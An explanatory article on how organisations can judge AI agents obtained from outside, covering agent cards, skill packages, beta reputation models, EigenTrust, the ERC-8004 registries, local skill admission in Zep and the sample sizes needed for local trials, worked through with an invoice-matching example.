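# Trust and Reputation for AI Agents Shared Between Organisations

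## What an organisation knows about an agent it takes in from outside

An AI agent consists of a language model and its instructions, tools and permissions, and can carry out tasks in several steps. Many organisations use agents that someone else built, including some that other organisations have already used. The receiving organisation has to decide what an agent may do before seeing it work. Research on trust and reputation for AI agents examines what evidence exists for that decision, who produced it, and how much of it still holds once the agent has moved.

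The question is older than language models. Researchers worked on it for electronic commerce in the early 2000s. Jøsang (2007) noted in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that few practical methods existed for judging an online service before depending on it.

Suppose a manufacturer is considering an agent that matches supplier invoices to purchase orders. The agent has succeeded at 980 of 1,000 tasks at one other firm and has no history at the manufacturer. This is about as simple as such evidence gets, because it is a plain count for one kind of task from one earlier user. Even so, it is hard to know what the manufacturer should conclude from it.

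### What the agent consists of

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of agents in use, breaks each system down into parts such as its base model, how it implements reasoning, and its tools. In the invoice agent, the base model reads the documents. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, splits the job into steps and feeds the results back. Connectors let the agent look up purchase orders in the accounting system, and permissions determine whether it may approve a payment or only propose one.

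A deployment is one agent working in one organisation, with that organisation's data, tools and rules. The 980 successes came from a deployment at another firm. That firm's suppliers, the tidiness of its purchase orders and perhaps a clerk who removed unusual cases beforehand all affected the number, and none of them comes with the agent.

The second edition of the Index, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that safety-critical behaviour emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. On this view, a buyer who reads only the model's documentation risks false assurance.

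### Three ways in

An agent can reach a new organisation as a remote service, as a copied package, or through a vendor who sets it up for one customer after another. The route strongly affects what the organisation can observe.

With a remote service, the agent stays on its provider's machines and the customer sends it work. Google published a protocol for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and it reached a stable version 1.0 in March 2026. The provider publishes an agent card, a small file that lists the agent's name, provider, version, address and abilities. According to *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's (2026) guide for developers, the customer gets the card, an identifier for each task, and the states the task passes through. The customer does not get the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is by design, and the A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* describes the remote agent as "opaque"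 from the customer's side.

Very little on the card is evidence of performance. Google Cloud's documentation describes the listed abilities as actions the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", but the provider writes the list. The sample card that Ghumare reproduces has no model name or success rate, and he remarks that the examples on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation. A card can carry a digital signature, which helps the customer check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its claims are accurate.

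The task states need the same care, because the remote agent reports a task as completed. An agent can promptly report completion even when it has matched an invoice to the wrong purchase order, so the manufacturer has to check the match to know whether it is correct.

A package gives the receiver much more to inspect. In the Agent Skills format, which the AI developer Anthropic turned into an open standard in December 2025, a skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. (In A2A, a "skill" is only a description of an ability, listed on the agent's card.) Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) says the folder contains one file that opens with a name and a description, followed by the instructions, plus any reference files and scripts the author adds. The manufacturer can read all of it before installing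 anything. Anthropic recommends auditing skills from less-trusted sources this way, checking especially for code dependencies and instructions that connect the agent to outside networks.

The folder may not contain any history, however. The format requires only a name and a description as metadata, so the author, the test results and the model used in testing may all be missing. In *Agent Skills*, the programmer Simon Willison called the specification "heavily under-specified". Even a perfect copy of the folder may behave differently at another firm. A script inside it should treat the same input the same way at both firms, but the effect of the written instructions depends on the model used. If the manufacturer runs a different model from the first firm, the 980 successes belong, strictly speaking, to a different agent.

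A vendor who moves an agent from one customer to the next keeps the platform but rebuilds the setup around it. Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze, a product of the software company HubSpot, whose business customers create agents by filling in templates. The customer configures the tools and decides which actions need approval, while the platform selects the model automatically. They call the deployed agent a joint product of the platform provider and the customer, in which neither fully sees what the other contributed. The provider cannot anticipate every setting, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

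The vendor also knows how earlier customers fared, but a new customer learns only what the vendor is willing and free to share. HubSpot, for instance, reported that Breeze had been through a penetration test (an attempt by specialists to break in), but Staufer and colleagues found no public account of the method or results.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes black-box from white-box monitoring. Under black-box monitoring, the organisation that delegates a task sees inputs, outputs and direct consequences. Under white-box monitoring, it can also inspect internal states, reasoning and decision logic. An organisation that uses an agent as a remote service is usually limited to black-box monitoring. If it receives the agent as a package, it can inspect the instructions and code, though the model that runs them may itself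 be a remote service. Even a full reasoning trace is imperfect evidence, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer.

### Trust, reputation and evidence

Trust is how far an organisation is willing to rely on an outside agent for a particular task. Reputation is the public record of the agent's past behaviour, together with what others report about it. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing reputation as a public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that depends on the context. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of an organisation's threshold for a high-stakes task.

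They also define trust as a degree of belief in the agent's capability, and it helps to distinguish that belief from the threshold. The manufacturer might fully believe that the agent gets 98 invoices in 100 right and still refuse to let it release payments. At that rate, the agent would make about a dozen mistakes in 600 invoices a month. That is tolerable if a mistake means that a clerk has to recheck an invoice, but much less so if it means that the firm pays a supplier twice.

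Jøsang (2009), in a tutorial on trust management, described trust as a relationship in which both parties have something at stake. The trusting party wants to assess the other's dependability, while the trusted party wants to present its own competence and honesty favourably. He called these activities "assessment" and "marketing". An agent card is marketing in this sense, even when it is entirely true, and so is a success count that a vendor has chosen for a sales meeting.

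Trust calibration means matching an organisation's reliance on an agent to the agent's reliability. The manufacturer will accept wrong matches if it trusts the agent too much, and its clerks will redo correct work if it trusts the agent too little. To calibrate its trust, it can use local evidence, which is the results of the agent's work in the deployment where the decision arises, and an outside record, which consists of results, ratings or success counts from other deployments. Here the outside record covers 1,000 tasks and the local evidence covers none. Without the outside record, the manufacturer would face the newcomer problem (also known as cold start) in its pure form, with no history to judge the agent by.

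### From counts to an estimate

Turning a count into an estimate requires an assumption about how successes arise. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed an approach for electronic commerce that is common in reputation research. The simplest version assumes that the agent succeeds at each task with a fixed but unknown probability p, independently of the other tasks. It represents the uncertainty about p with a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape is determined by two numbers, α and β.

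Before any results come in, every value of p is equally likely. This flat starting curve, the prior, is Beta(1,1), which *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) equates with complete uncertainty. If the agent then succeeds s times and fails f times, the probability of those results for a given p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. Multiplying the prior by this expression and rescaling gives Beta(s + 1, f + 1), so each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β.

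The usual single-number estimate is the mean of the curve, α/(α + β), which *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) gives as the reputation of a seller. With the flat prior it becomes:

estimated success rate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

For the outside record, s is 980 and f is 20, so the estimate is 981/1,002, or about 0.98. For the local record, s and f are both zero, so the estimate is 0.5.

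The 0.5 is the midpoint of a curve that rules nothing out, not a forecast that the agent will get half its invoices wrong. The central 95% of that curve runs from 0.025 to 0.975, while the same interval for the outside record runs from roughly 0.97 to 0.99. The prior has little effect on the outside estimate because that record contains a thousand results, but the local estimate depends entirely on the prior.

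A few local tasks can change the local figure a lot. After 46 successes in a row, the mean would be 47/48, about 0.98 again, but the standard deviation would be more than four times that of the outside estimate. A failure on the first invoice would lower the mean to 1/3. Two agents can have the same mean with very different amounts of evidence behind it, which is a good reason to report the spread, or at least the number of tasks, next to the estimate.

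The 0.98 estimates how often the agent succeeds on the other firm's tasks, under that firm's rules and by its definition of success. The 0.5 is based on the manufacturer's own results, which so far give no information about how often the agent succeeds there. The manufacturer wants to know the chance that the agent will handle its next invoice correctly, and neither number provides that.

Pooling the counts and applying the 0.98 to the manufacturer assumes that its invoices share the same p as the other firm's, and the formula doesn't test this. If the first firm received tidy electronic invoices and the manufacturer receives scans in two currencies, the narrow interval around 0.98 is precise only for the first firm's invoices. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, whether it took up a minute of a clerk's time or caused a duplicate payment.

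### What developers disclose

The manufacturer would want to see more than a success count. It might ask how the agent behaves when someone plants misleading instructions in an invoice, or whether an outside party has ever tested it. For most prominent agents, this information is not public. The AI Agent Index's page on its 2025 edition, published in February 2026, reports that only 4 of 30 agents had agent-specific system cards. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and 23 had no third-party testing information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a system card as a formal safety and evaluation document that covers matters such as autonomy, behaviour and real-world risks.

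The four agents with such cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all made by companies that also build the underlying models. Agents for business workflows, the category closest to invoice matching, did worst. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 69 of the 104 safety-related entries in that group.

These figures describe public disclosure as of 31 December 2025, and some developers may have published more since. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the compilers read documents and did not test the agents. Developers may also have results that they show only to customers. An agent that only matched invoices would not have qualified for the Index, because the compilers left out domain-specific products. A system card would not settle the manufacturer's question either, because it can cover an agent's safety thoroughly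 and still omit how often the agent matches invoices correctly.

Another question is who is behind the agent. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, Riley (2026) argues that when software handles personal data on a user's behalf, one needs to know the entity behind the software, its privacy policy and its security methods, and to confirm that the user has authorised it. Riley's organisation runs a registry built around these questions, so he has an interest in the answer. But the questions also apply to an invoice agent with access to supplier bank details, and they can't be answered from a success count of 980 in 1,000.

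The manufacturer could rely on a public record that many organisations contribute to and all of them can consult. It could set aside the 980 outside successes and make the agent earn trust anew on the manufacturer's invoices. It could count each outside success as a fraction of a local one. Or it could limit and check the agent so closely that the record matters less. People who defend these four positions disagree about whether success carries over between organisations, whether anyone should believe the ratings, and how much of a record still applies after the agent or its setting changes. They also disagree about how an agent should start on low trust, and whether the people and machines that read trust evidence use it well.

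## The case for relying on a shared public record

Organisations that test the same agent separately repeat one another's work. The manufacturer handles about 600 invoices a month, so it would need about seven weeks of live work to watch an agent process 1,000 of them, with a clerk checking every match. It would then have to repeat this for each rival agent. A shared record lets organisations divide the work. Jøsang and Ismail mention an early version from online shopping, in which staff at Consumer Reports made test purchases from merchants and published ratings. One test served many buyers, and a new merchant could get a rating before it had many customers.

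Pooling results helps most with rare failures. Suppose the agent causes a duplicate payment once in every 2,000 invoices on average. The chance of seeing at least one in n invoices is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^n, which is 26% for the 600 invoices in the manufacturer's first month. If twenty firms of the same size share their results, they process 12,000 invoices that month, and the chance is above 99%. A clean record also becomes more informative. After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.5% after 600 invoices and 0.025% after 12,000. This assumes that the firms face the same failure rate, and that someone notices and reports each duplicate. Jøsang and Ismail warn that people often don't give feedback, and that negative feedback is especially hard to get.

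A public record also gives providers a reason to behave well. Jøsang and Ismail present reputation as a substitute for legal enforcement, which is often impractical online because the jurisdiction is unclear or a lawsuit would cost more than the contract is worth. If a bad report on the record would cost a provider $2,000 a month in lost business for a year, cheating has to bring in more than $24,000 to be profitable.

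Some frauds do bring in more than that. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, but there had been no sign of the fraud in the men's ratings.

### Adding up reports and letting old ones fade

The beta reputation system, which gave an estimate of 0.98 for the 980 successes and 20 failures, extends easily to reports from many organisations. A central service adds up everyone's successes and failures and puts the totals into the same formula. The reports have to be independent, because if the first firm and the vendor both submit the same 1,000 tasks, the service counts them twice. A report can be fractional, such as half a success and half a failure for a match that needed a small correction. The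 service can also give more weight to transactions of higher value.

Agents change over time, so old results may be a poor guide to current behaviour. The basic beta model is static, as ElSalamouny (2009) notes, and ignores this. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before the service adds a new result, it multiplies the old totals by λ:

new s = λ × old s + 1 after a success, or + 0 after a failure

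new f = λ × old f + 0 after a success, or + 1 after a failure

When λ = 1, old results keep their full weight, and when λ = 0, only the latest result counts. For values in between, a result that is k tasks old has a weight of λ^k, so the total weight of the record can never exceed that of 1/(1 − λ) new results.

The effect on the invoice agent depends on when its 20 failures happened. Suppose λ is 0.99. If the failures were its first 20 tasks, they have almost no weight by the end, and the estimate is 0.99. If they were its last 20 tasks, perhaps because someone had just replaced the model, the estimate is 0.81. Without forgetting, both histories give 0.98. The manufacturer can't tell these histories apart from the count alone, so a shared record that keeps results in order is more useful than a vendor's total.

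Forgetting weakens the argument for pooling, however. With λ at 0.99, the record never carries more weight than 100 tasks at full weight, far too few to estimate a failure rate of one in 2,000. A duplicate payment from 500 tasks ago would have a weight of less than 0.01. Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting λ according to how fast the rated party is likely to change, but a service meant to both track recent changes and keep evidence of rare disasters probably needs two records.

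Storj Labs (2022), which runs a network for storing files on many people's computers, uses Jøsang and Ismail's update rule in its code to rate those computers. Jøsang and Ismail themselves give only calculated examples as evidence, and they assume that nobody in the system can change identity.

### Weighting raters by their own standing

A plain sum gives careful and careless raters equal influence. Jøsang and Ismail offer an optional discount based on the rater's own reputation. If a rater has g good reports and b bad ones, each single result it submits counts as this fraction of a result:

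2g / (3(b + 2) + 2g)

A rater with five good reports and no bad ones gets 10/16, or 0.625, and a rater with no history gets zero. The size of each report also matters a great deal. If the first firm had five good reports and submitted its 1,000 results one at a time, they would count as 625. If it submitted them as one bundle of 980 successes and 20 failures, the general version of the formula would reduce them to about five. Anyone who runs such a service therefore has to decide what counts as one report.

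A rater's reputation depends on ratings from others, whose own reputations depend on ratings too. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) addresses this circularity in file-sharing networks, where malicious users were passing off fake files as real ones. Each participant subtracts the number of unsatisfactory dealings it has had with another participant from the number of satisfactory ones, and replaces any negative balance with zero. It then divides each balance by the sum of all its balances, so that the scores it gives add up to 1 and it can't gain influence by awarding enormous scores.

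A participant's global trust is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the global trust of the participant that gives it. The calculation starts with equal trust for everyone and repeats until the values settle. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, hire one another. A has a balance of 8 with B and 2 with C. B has a balance of 5 with each of the others. C has a balance of 10 with A. C has had two good jobs and six bad ones with B, so its balance there is −4, which counts as zero.

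| Rater | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – |

Each agent starts with 1/3. After one round, A has 0.50, B has 0.27 and C has 0.23, which are the averages of the shares when every rater counts equally. After two rounds the values are 0.37, 0.40 and 0.23, and they settle at about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. B ends up above its simple average of 0.27 because its praise comes from A, the most trusted agent.

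Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of dividing up trust this way. C's six bad jobs with B produce a score of zero, the same as if they had never dealt with each other. The scores are also relative, so B, with 0.33, could be an excellent agent or only the second-best of a poor group. A manufacturer that wants 98 correct matches in 100 can't tell from that score whether B meets the requirement.

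Groups that praise only one another are a further problem. Suppose B and C start giving all their trust to each other. A's score drops to zero after one round, and B and C hold all the trust. Kamvar and colleagues counter this with pre-trusted participants, such as the network's designers, who receive a fixed fraction of all trust in every round. If A is the pre-trusted participant and the fraction is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.20 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.37 for C.

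B and C still have 80% of the trust because A has rated them positively. If A had no positive balance with either, the algorithm would assign A's share to the pre-trusted participants, which here means A itself, and B and C would end at zero. The defence is therefore strong against a ring that no trusted participant has rated positively, but much weaker against one whose members did some honest work first, as the men with the painting had.

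Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust reduced bad downloads in simulation, even when up to 70% of participants colluded. The method assumes that those who provide good files tend to give honest ratings. This is doubtful in a market for agents, because a provider can do excellent work and still want to mark down a competitor.

### A public register of agents and ratings

Any scoring method needs somewhere to keep the reports. ERC-8004 provides this on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single company can rewrite. ERC-8004 has been live on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records on Ethereum and two other blockchains by 13 May. But most registrations were placeholders, and at most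 15% of the agents on each blockchain had a valid registration file with a live service address.

The design has three registries, which are programs on the ledger. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that points to its registration file. The file describes the agent and can link to its A2A agent card. Whoever holds the token owns the identity and can sell it.

The Reputation Registry stores each piece of feedback as a record containing the agent's number, the rater's address, a value with its number of decimal places, and up to two tags for what the value measures. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, for example, an uptime of 99.77% becomes 9977 with two decimals, and a success rate of 89% becomes 89 with none. The first firm could therefore report the invoice agent as 98 under the tag "successRate". The manufacturer could not tell from those fields whether the 98%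 came from 1,000 tasks or 50.

The record can link to an optional separate file, in which the rater can give the number of tasks, identify the task and include proof of payment. In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, Singh (2026) regards a review with a payment receipt as much stronger evidence than a bare score from an unknown address. Raters can withdraw a record, but it stays visible, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a response, such as an agent's evidence that it paid a refund.

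Even a full record needs careful reading. Quicknode, another infrastructure company, displays a record from June 2026 that gives an agent 82 for "accuracy", with a second tag for decoding software. According to the task description, the reviewer looked at the agent's declared role, registration and agent card, and confirmed that it was present and responsive. These checks do not measure how accurately the agent decodes.

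The rules on who may rate have changed since the first draft. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed that an agent should authorise a client to give feedback when it accepted the client's task, with the ratings stored outside the blockchain. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, put a score between 0 and 100 on the blockchain but still required authorisation. The current version lets any address rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and operators can't rate their own. An agent therefore can't block a dissatisfied client by refusing authorisation, but it is also easier to mount a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many false identities to produce ratings. Xiong and colleagues flagged more than half of the reviewers on each blockchain for such attacks.

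The Validation Registry is for independent checks. An agent asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator records a result, perhaps after rerunning the task. The registry is not yet available on the main networks. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it on test networks only, and in September Singh wrote that its designers had withdrawn it for rework. An organisation that consults ERC-8004 today can see what clients reported, but not the independent checks intended for riskier work.

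### Why the register has no official score

The contract stores raw feedback and leaves scoring to whoever reads it. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004* on an Ethereum forum, the designers said they kept ratings off the ledger in the first draft mainly because they expected readers to combine many reports and filter or weight them by rater, which is hard to do on a blockchain. Other participants objected to any single score. One argued that it would encourage monopoly. Another pointed out that Alice and Charlie may rightly trust Bob to different degrees, and that Alice may trust him with one kind of work but not another. One participant argued that aggregate scores are still useful, since someone choosing an agent for future work needs more than separate reviews, and wanted several providers to publish competing scores.

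The contract can still calculate a summary, but the reader has to choose the raters. According to docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library that reads the registries, a request for a summary must name the addresses to include. This resembles the choice of pre-trusted participants in EigenTrust. A manufacturer that knows ten honest firms in its industry can get a useful summary from their reports, but one that knows nobody has to find out whom to believe before the record is of much use.

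In practice, services that read the register have reintroduced single scores. Quicknode publishes its own score from 0 to 100 for every agent it indexes, along with four sub-scores and a confidence tier. In one revision, it restricted which tags it accepts and excluded values outside the range, which it had previously changed to the nearest limit. Under the old rule, a response time of 560 milliseconds could have counted as a perfect 100. Quicknode publishes its formula, so anyone can check the calculation, but another service could apply a different formula to the same feedback and rank the agents differently.

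This division between shared reports and private judgement matches the distinction that Tomašev and colleagues draw between reputation as public history and trust as a private threshold. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes how people and agents should hand tasks to one another. It lists features of a task that affect how much trust it requires, including whether someone can easily verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. A proposed invoice match is easy to verify and undo, while a released payment is harder to reverse and so requires more trust.

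Tomašev and colleagues also observe that tasks whose results are hard to verify require either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Buyers seem to need a public record most for these tasks, because they can't easily check the work, but earlier clients couldn't easily check it either. If those clients couldn't tell whether the agent's research report was correct, their ratings mostly reflect how convincing it seemed. A public record is more reliable for work like invoice matching, where errors eventually show up in the accounts.

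The same paper applies the economic idea that firms compare the cost of doing work internally with the cost of contracting it out. An agent that needs something done can do it alone, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or hire a stranger. These options differ in cost and level of confidence. A public record is useful in practice because it makes hiring a stranger cheaper. It is worth consulting if it removes even some doubt at a lower cost than a private trial.

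### Separate reputations for separate tasks

An agent that is excellent at matching invoices may be poor at reviewing contracts, and a single average score hides this. AgentReputation, a proposed framework, addresses this with context-specific reputation cards, so that good results in one kind of work don't raise an agent's standing in another.

Separating an agent's record by type of task leaves less evidence in each category. Suppose the invoice agent's 1,000 tasks fall into 20 categories by document type, language and currency, and one category contains only five tasks. If the agent succeeded at all five, its estimated success rate there is 6/7, or 0.86, with a wide spread around it, so it is almost a newcomer in that category. Broader categories would reduce this problem but hide differences between tasks.

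In *TrustFlow*, Seliuchenko (2026) proposes avoiding fixed categories by giving each agent a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score. The vector's direction represents what the agent is good at, and its length represents how much reputation it has built up. The numbers come from an embedding model, which turns text into a point in a space where texts on similar topics lie close together.

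In TrustFlow, as in EigenTrust, reputation passes from one agent to another when they interact, but the topic of the interaction limits how much passes. Suppose there are only two dimensions, invoices and contracts, and an agent has a reputation of 9 for invoices and 1 for contracts. If it hires another agent to review a contract, the simplest of TrustFlow's rules passes on only the 1, before the usual weighting. With a single score, the agent's reputation for invoice work would also have added to what it passed to the contract reviewer. To find an agent for a user, the system turns the user's query into a vector too, multiplies it with each agent's reputation, number by number, and adds up the results. The agent in this example would score 9 on a query about invoices and 1 on a query about contracts.

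Seliuchenko, of the agent company robutler.ai, tested TrustFlow on 50 agents across eight fields, measuring the share of relevant agents among the top five results (precision at five). The best versions reached 98% when the network had many interactions and 78% when it had few, and simulated attacks reduced precision by at most four percentage points. The benchmark was small, was built by TrustFlow's designer, and included two malicious agents among the 50. It tested how well TrustFlow finds agents in the right field, but the manufacturer also needs to know how often an agent gets its invoices right.

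Confidential work is a practical difficulty for TrustFlow. When the content of an interaction isn't available, the system estimates the topic from the two agents' profiles, and in the experiments it reduced the interaction's weight to 0.3. Few companies would publish the text of their suppliers' invoices, so much of the evidence about business agents could be this weaker kind.

Even with the full text, tasks on similar topics can differ in difficulty. An embedding model might place tidy invoices and blurred scans close together, so the first firm's results could count almost fully towards work the agent has never done.

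### The company behind the agent

The incentive argument depends on someone having a reputation to lose, and it isn't obvious that an agent does. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. If so, a bad rating affects an agent's behaviour only when its operator cares enough to fix the agent. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, goes further and holds that an agent's credibility comes from the company behind it.

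An established supplier's record provides some evidence about its new agent, even if nobody has used that agent before. The company keeps its name when it replaces the model inside an agent, and a customer can sign a contract with it and sue it. It could also lose revenue from many customers if one agent fails publicly.

The argument also benefits Salesforce, since it favours large, familiar companies over small suppliers with better agents. A company's name is a coarse measure too, because a supplier's agent that matches invoices superbly would carry the same reputation as its agent that handles refunds badly. Having a name to protect does not make companies publish what a buyer wants to know, either. The AI Agent Index found gaps in safety disclosures.

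A public register could in principle connect each agent to its owner's wider record. ERC-8004 already shows which blockchain wallet owns each agent, and Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum. A reader could group agents by wallet and judge each owner by all of its agents. But wallets are free to create, so an owner with a bad record can register the next agent from a new one. A company with contracts, staff and a registered legal name can't start again so easily, so a manufacturer that wants to hold someone responsible has good reason to check whether such a company owns the wallet.

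## The case for earning trust anew in each deployment

Some people argue that every deployment should start from local evidence, because a success rate depends on both the agent and the organisation's data, tools and rules. In their view, a manufacturer can find out how well an agent handles its invoices only by watching it work there, and a shared record is weak evidence. The name of the company behind the agent is also weak evidence. Knowing whom to sue is useful if the agent pays an invoice twice, but it would be more useful to know beforehand whether the agent can handle the manufacturer's invoices.

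Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took this view of ordinary software. They wrote that when people talk about a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They also pointed out that nobody knew how to measure how hard an environment is on a program. Without such a measure, a result from one site can't be converted into a prediction for the next.

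A very small difference between deployments can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a program with a maintenance mode that opens when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The combination never appears in the program's operating history, because nobody does maintenance during normal work. A new customer whose inputs are the same except that they occasionally include that combination will see the program fail repeatedly despite its clean history. Ladkin and Littlewood also mention a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

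Two deployments of an agent can differ by a single word in a rule. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two variants of one task, one calling for items that were "liked and downloaded" and the other for items that were "liked or downloaded". The skill written for the task kept only one of these rules, and some agents did worse with the skill than without it. Two firms' invoice rules could easily differ in the same way, with one firm paying when the order number and the delivery note both agree and the other paying when either does.

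### How Zep Agent Skills admits and rates a skill

Chalef and colleagues developed Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that works partly on this principle. It records an agent's attempts at tasks, and language models turn the verified successes into skills. Each deployed agent can search only its own namespace, which holds its attempts and skills.

Suppose the manufacturer's head office has a good skill for matching invoices, and its German subsidiary wants to use it. A person has to publish the skill to the subsidiary's namespace, where it arrives as a candidate. The subsidiary's agent can't find the skill until it passes the subsidiary's own admission policy. Zep checks the evidence behind the skill, the conditions in which it applies, and whether it conflicts with skills already in use. The subsidiary can also require human approval or a test with its own invoices, but it would have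 to run the test itself because Zep doesn't execute skills.

These extra requirements are optional. By default, Zep admits any candidate that passes its checks, so a skill can go into use before it has done any local tasks. However, Zep allows skills to be shared only within one security domain, such as one organisation, so the first firm could not publish its invoice skill to the manufacturer.

After admission, Zep counts a use of the skill as a trial only if it ended in success or failure and someone other than the agent verified the outcome. A person needs permission to verify, and a tool or outside system must be on the namespace's list of verifiers. The subsidiary could register its accounting system, for example. Zep confirms who sent a verdict but not whether the verdict is true. If the accounting system checks only that the amounts agree, it will verify a match to the wrong order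 when that order has the same amount.

The skill's trust value is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate. This interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share of successes, using the standard deviation that the true rate would imply. If p is the observed share, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, the lower end is:

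lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, this simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). After 20 successes in 20 trials, the trust value is 20/23.84, or about 0.84. One failure in the 20 would lower it to 0.76.

Zep also gives each skill one of three maturity tiers. A skill is provisional if its evidence comes from one successful attempt, however many retries that took. It is corroborated if the evidence comes from two or more separate attempts, and established once its trust value reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, this would take 35 successes in a row.

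A different number, the search weight, affects which skills an agent sees first. If n is now the number of separate attempts behind the skill, s the number of successful trials and t the number of all trials, then:

search weight = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

The constant k sets how many trials the initial evidence counts as. If k is 2 and the skill comes from one attempt, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(t + 2). This is the beta estimate with a flat prior, which gave the invoice agent 0.98. The table uses those settings.

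| Trials | Trust value | Search weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 |
| 1 success in 1 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 19 successes in 20 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 20 successes in 20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 980 successes in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The lower bound and the average suit different decisions, because errors have different consequences in each. Calling a skill established is a claim that it is reliable, and the lower bound prevents a few lucky successes from being enough to support it. The average suits ranking, which has to give new skills a chance. Zep multiplies the search weight by how well the skill's description matches the request, so a new skill with a weight near zero would rank too low to get the trials it needs to improve. Suppose one skill has succeeded in both of its two trials and another in 70 of 100. The average puts the newer skill slightly ahead, at 0.75 to 0.70, while the lower bound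 puts it far behind, at 0.34 to 0.60. If the newer skill turns out to be poor, verified failures will soon lower its rank.

There is no evidence yet that either number leads to better choices. In Chalef and colleagues' main experiments, a strong model solved tasks, Zep wrote skills from the strong model's successes, and three cheaper models then tried the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. But the agents chose from a fixed list, so the experiments did not test the search ranking, and no trials accumulated to change the trust values.

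*Skill-as-API* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which even local success doesn't earn lasting access. Each outside agent has one of four trust tiers. It drops a tier after three failures in a row. It also drops a tier after completing a joint project, although completion can't take it below the second-lowest tier. Its good work counts as evidence if it later asks for more access. This design suits occasional collaborators better than an invoice agent that works every day, since someone would have to keep restoring the invoice agent's access.

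### How many local tasks are enough?

At a failure rate of 5%, the chance that an agent completes 59 independent tasks without a failure is 0.95^59, just under 5%. An agent that completes all 59 has therefore either a failure rate below 5% or a run of luck that happens less than one time in 20. Quality Digest gives the general formula, known as the success run theorem:

number of tasks = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate)

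The table shows what this would involve for the manufacturer at 95% confidence, if a clerk needs three minutes to check each match.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks without a failure | Time at 600 invoices a month | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2 weeks | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months | 150 hours |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 5,990 | 10 months | 300 hours |

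In Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 99% confidence takes about 50% more tasks than 95% confidence. The trust value in Zep is slightly stricter than this table and takes 73 trials without a failure to reach 0.95. This is because a 95% Wilson interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the success run formula puts the whole 5% at one end.

A local trial needs few invoices when the target is modest, but it often fails good agents. If the invoice agent's true success rate at the manufacturer is 98%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 invoices without a mistake, even though its failure rate is well below the 5% limit. The manufacturer could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but it would then need 93 invoices for the same assurance, and the agent would still fail more often than not.

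Trying several agents creates the opposite risk. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-invoice trial. If the manufacturer tries ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. A clean trial is therefore weaker evidence when the agent was chosen from several than when it was the only one tried, and the manufacturer would benefit from testing the chosen agent again on fresh invoices.

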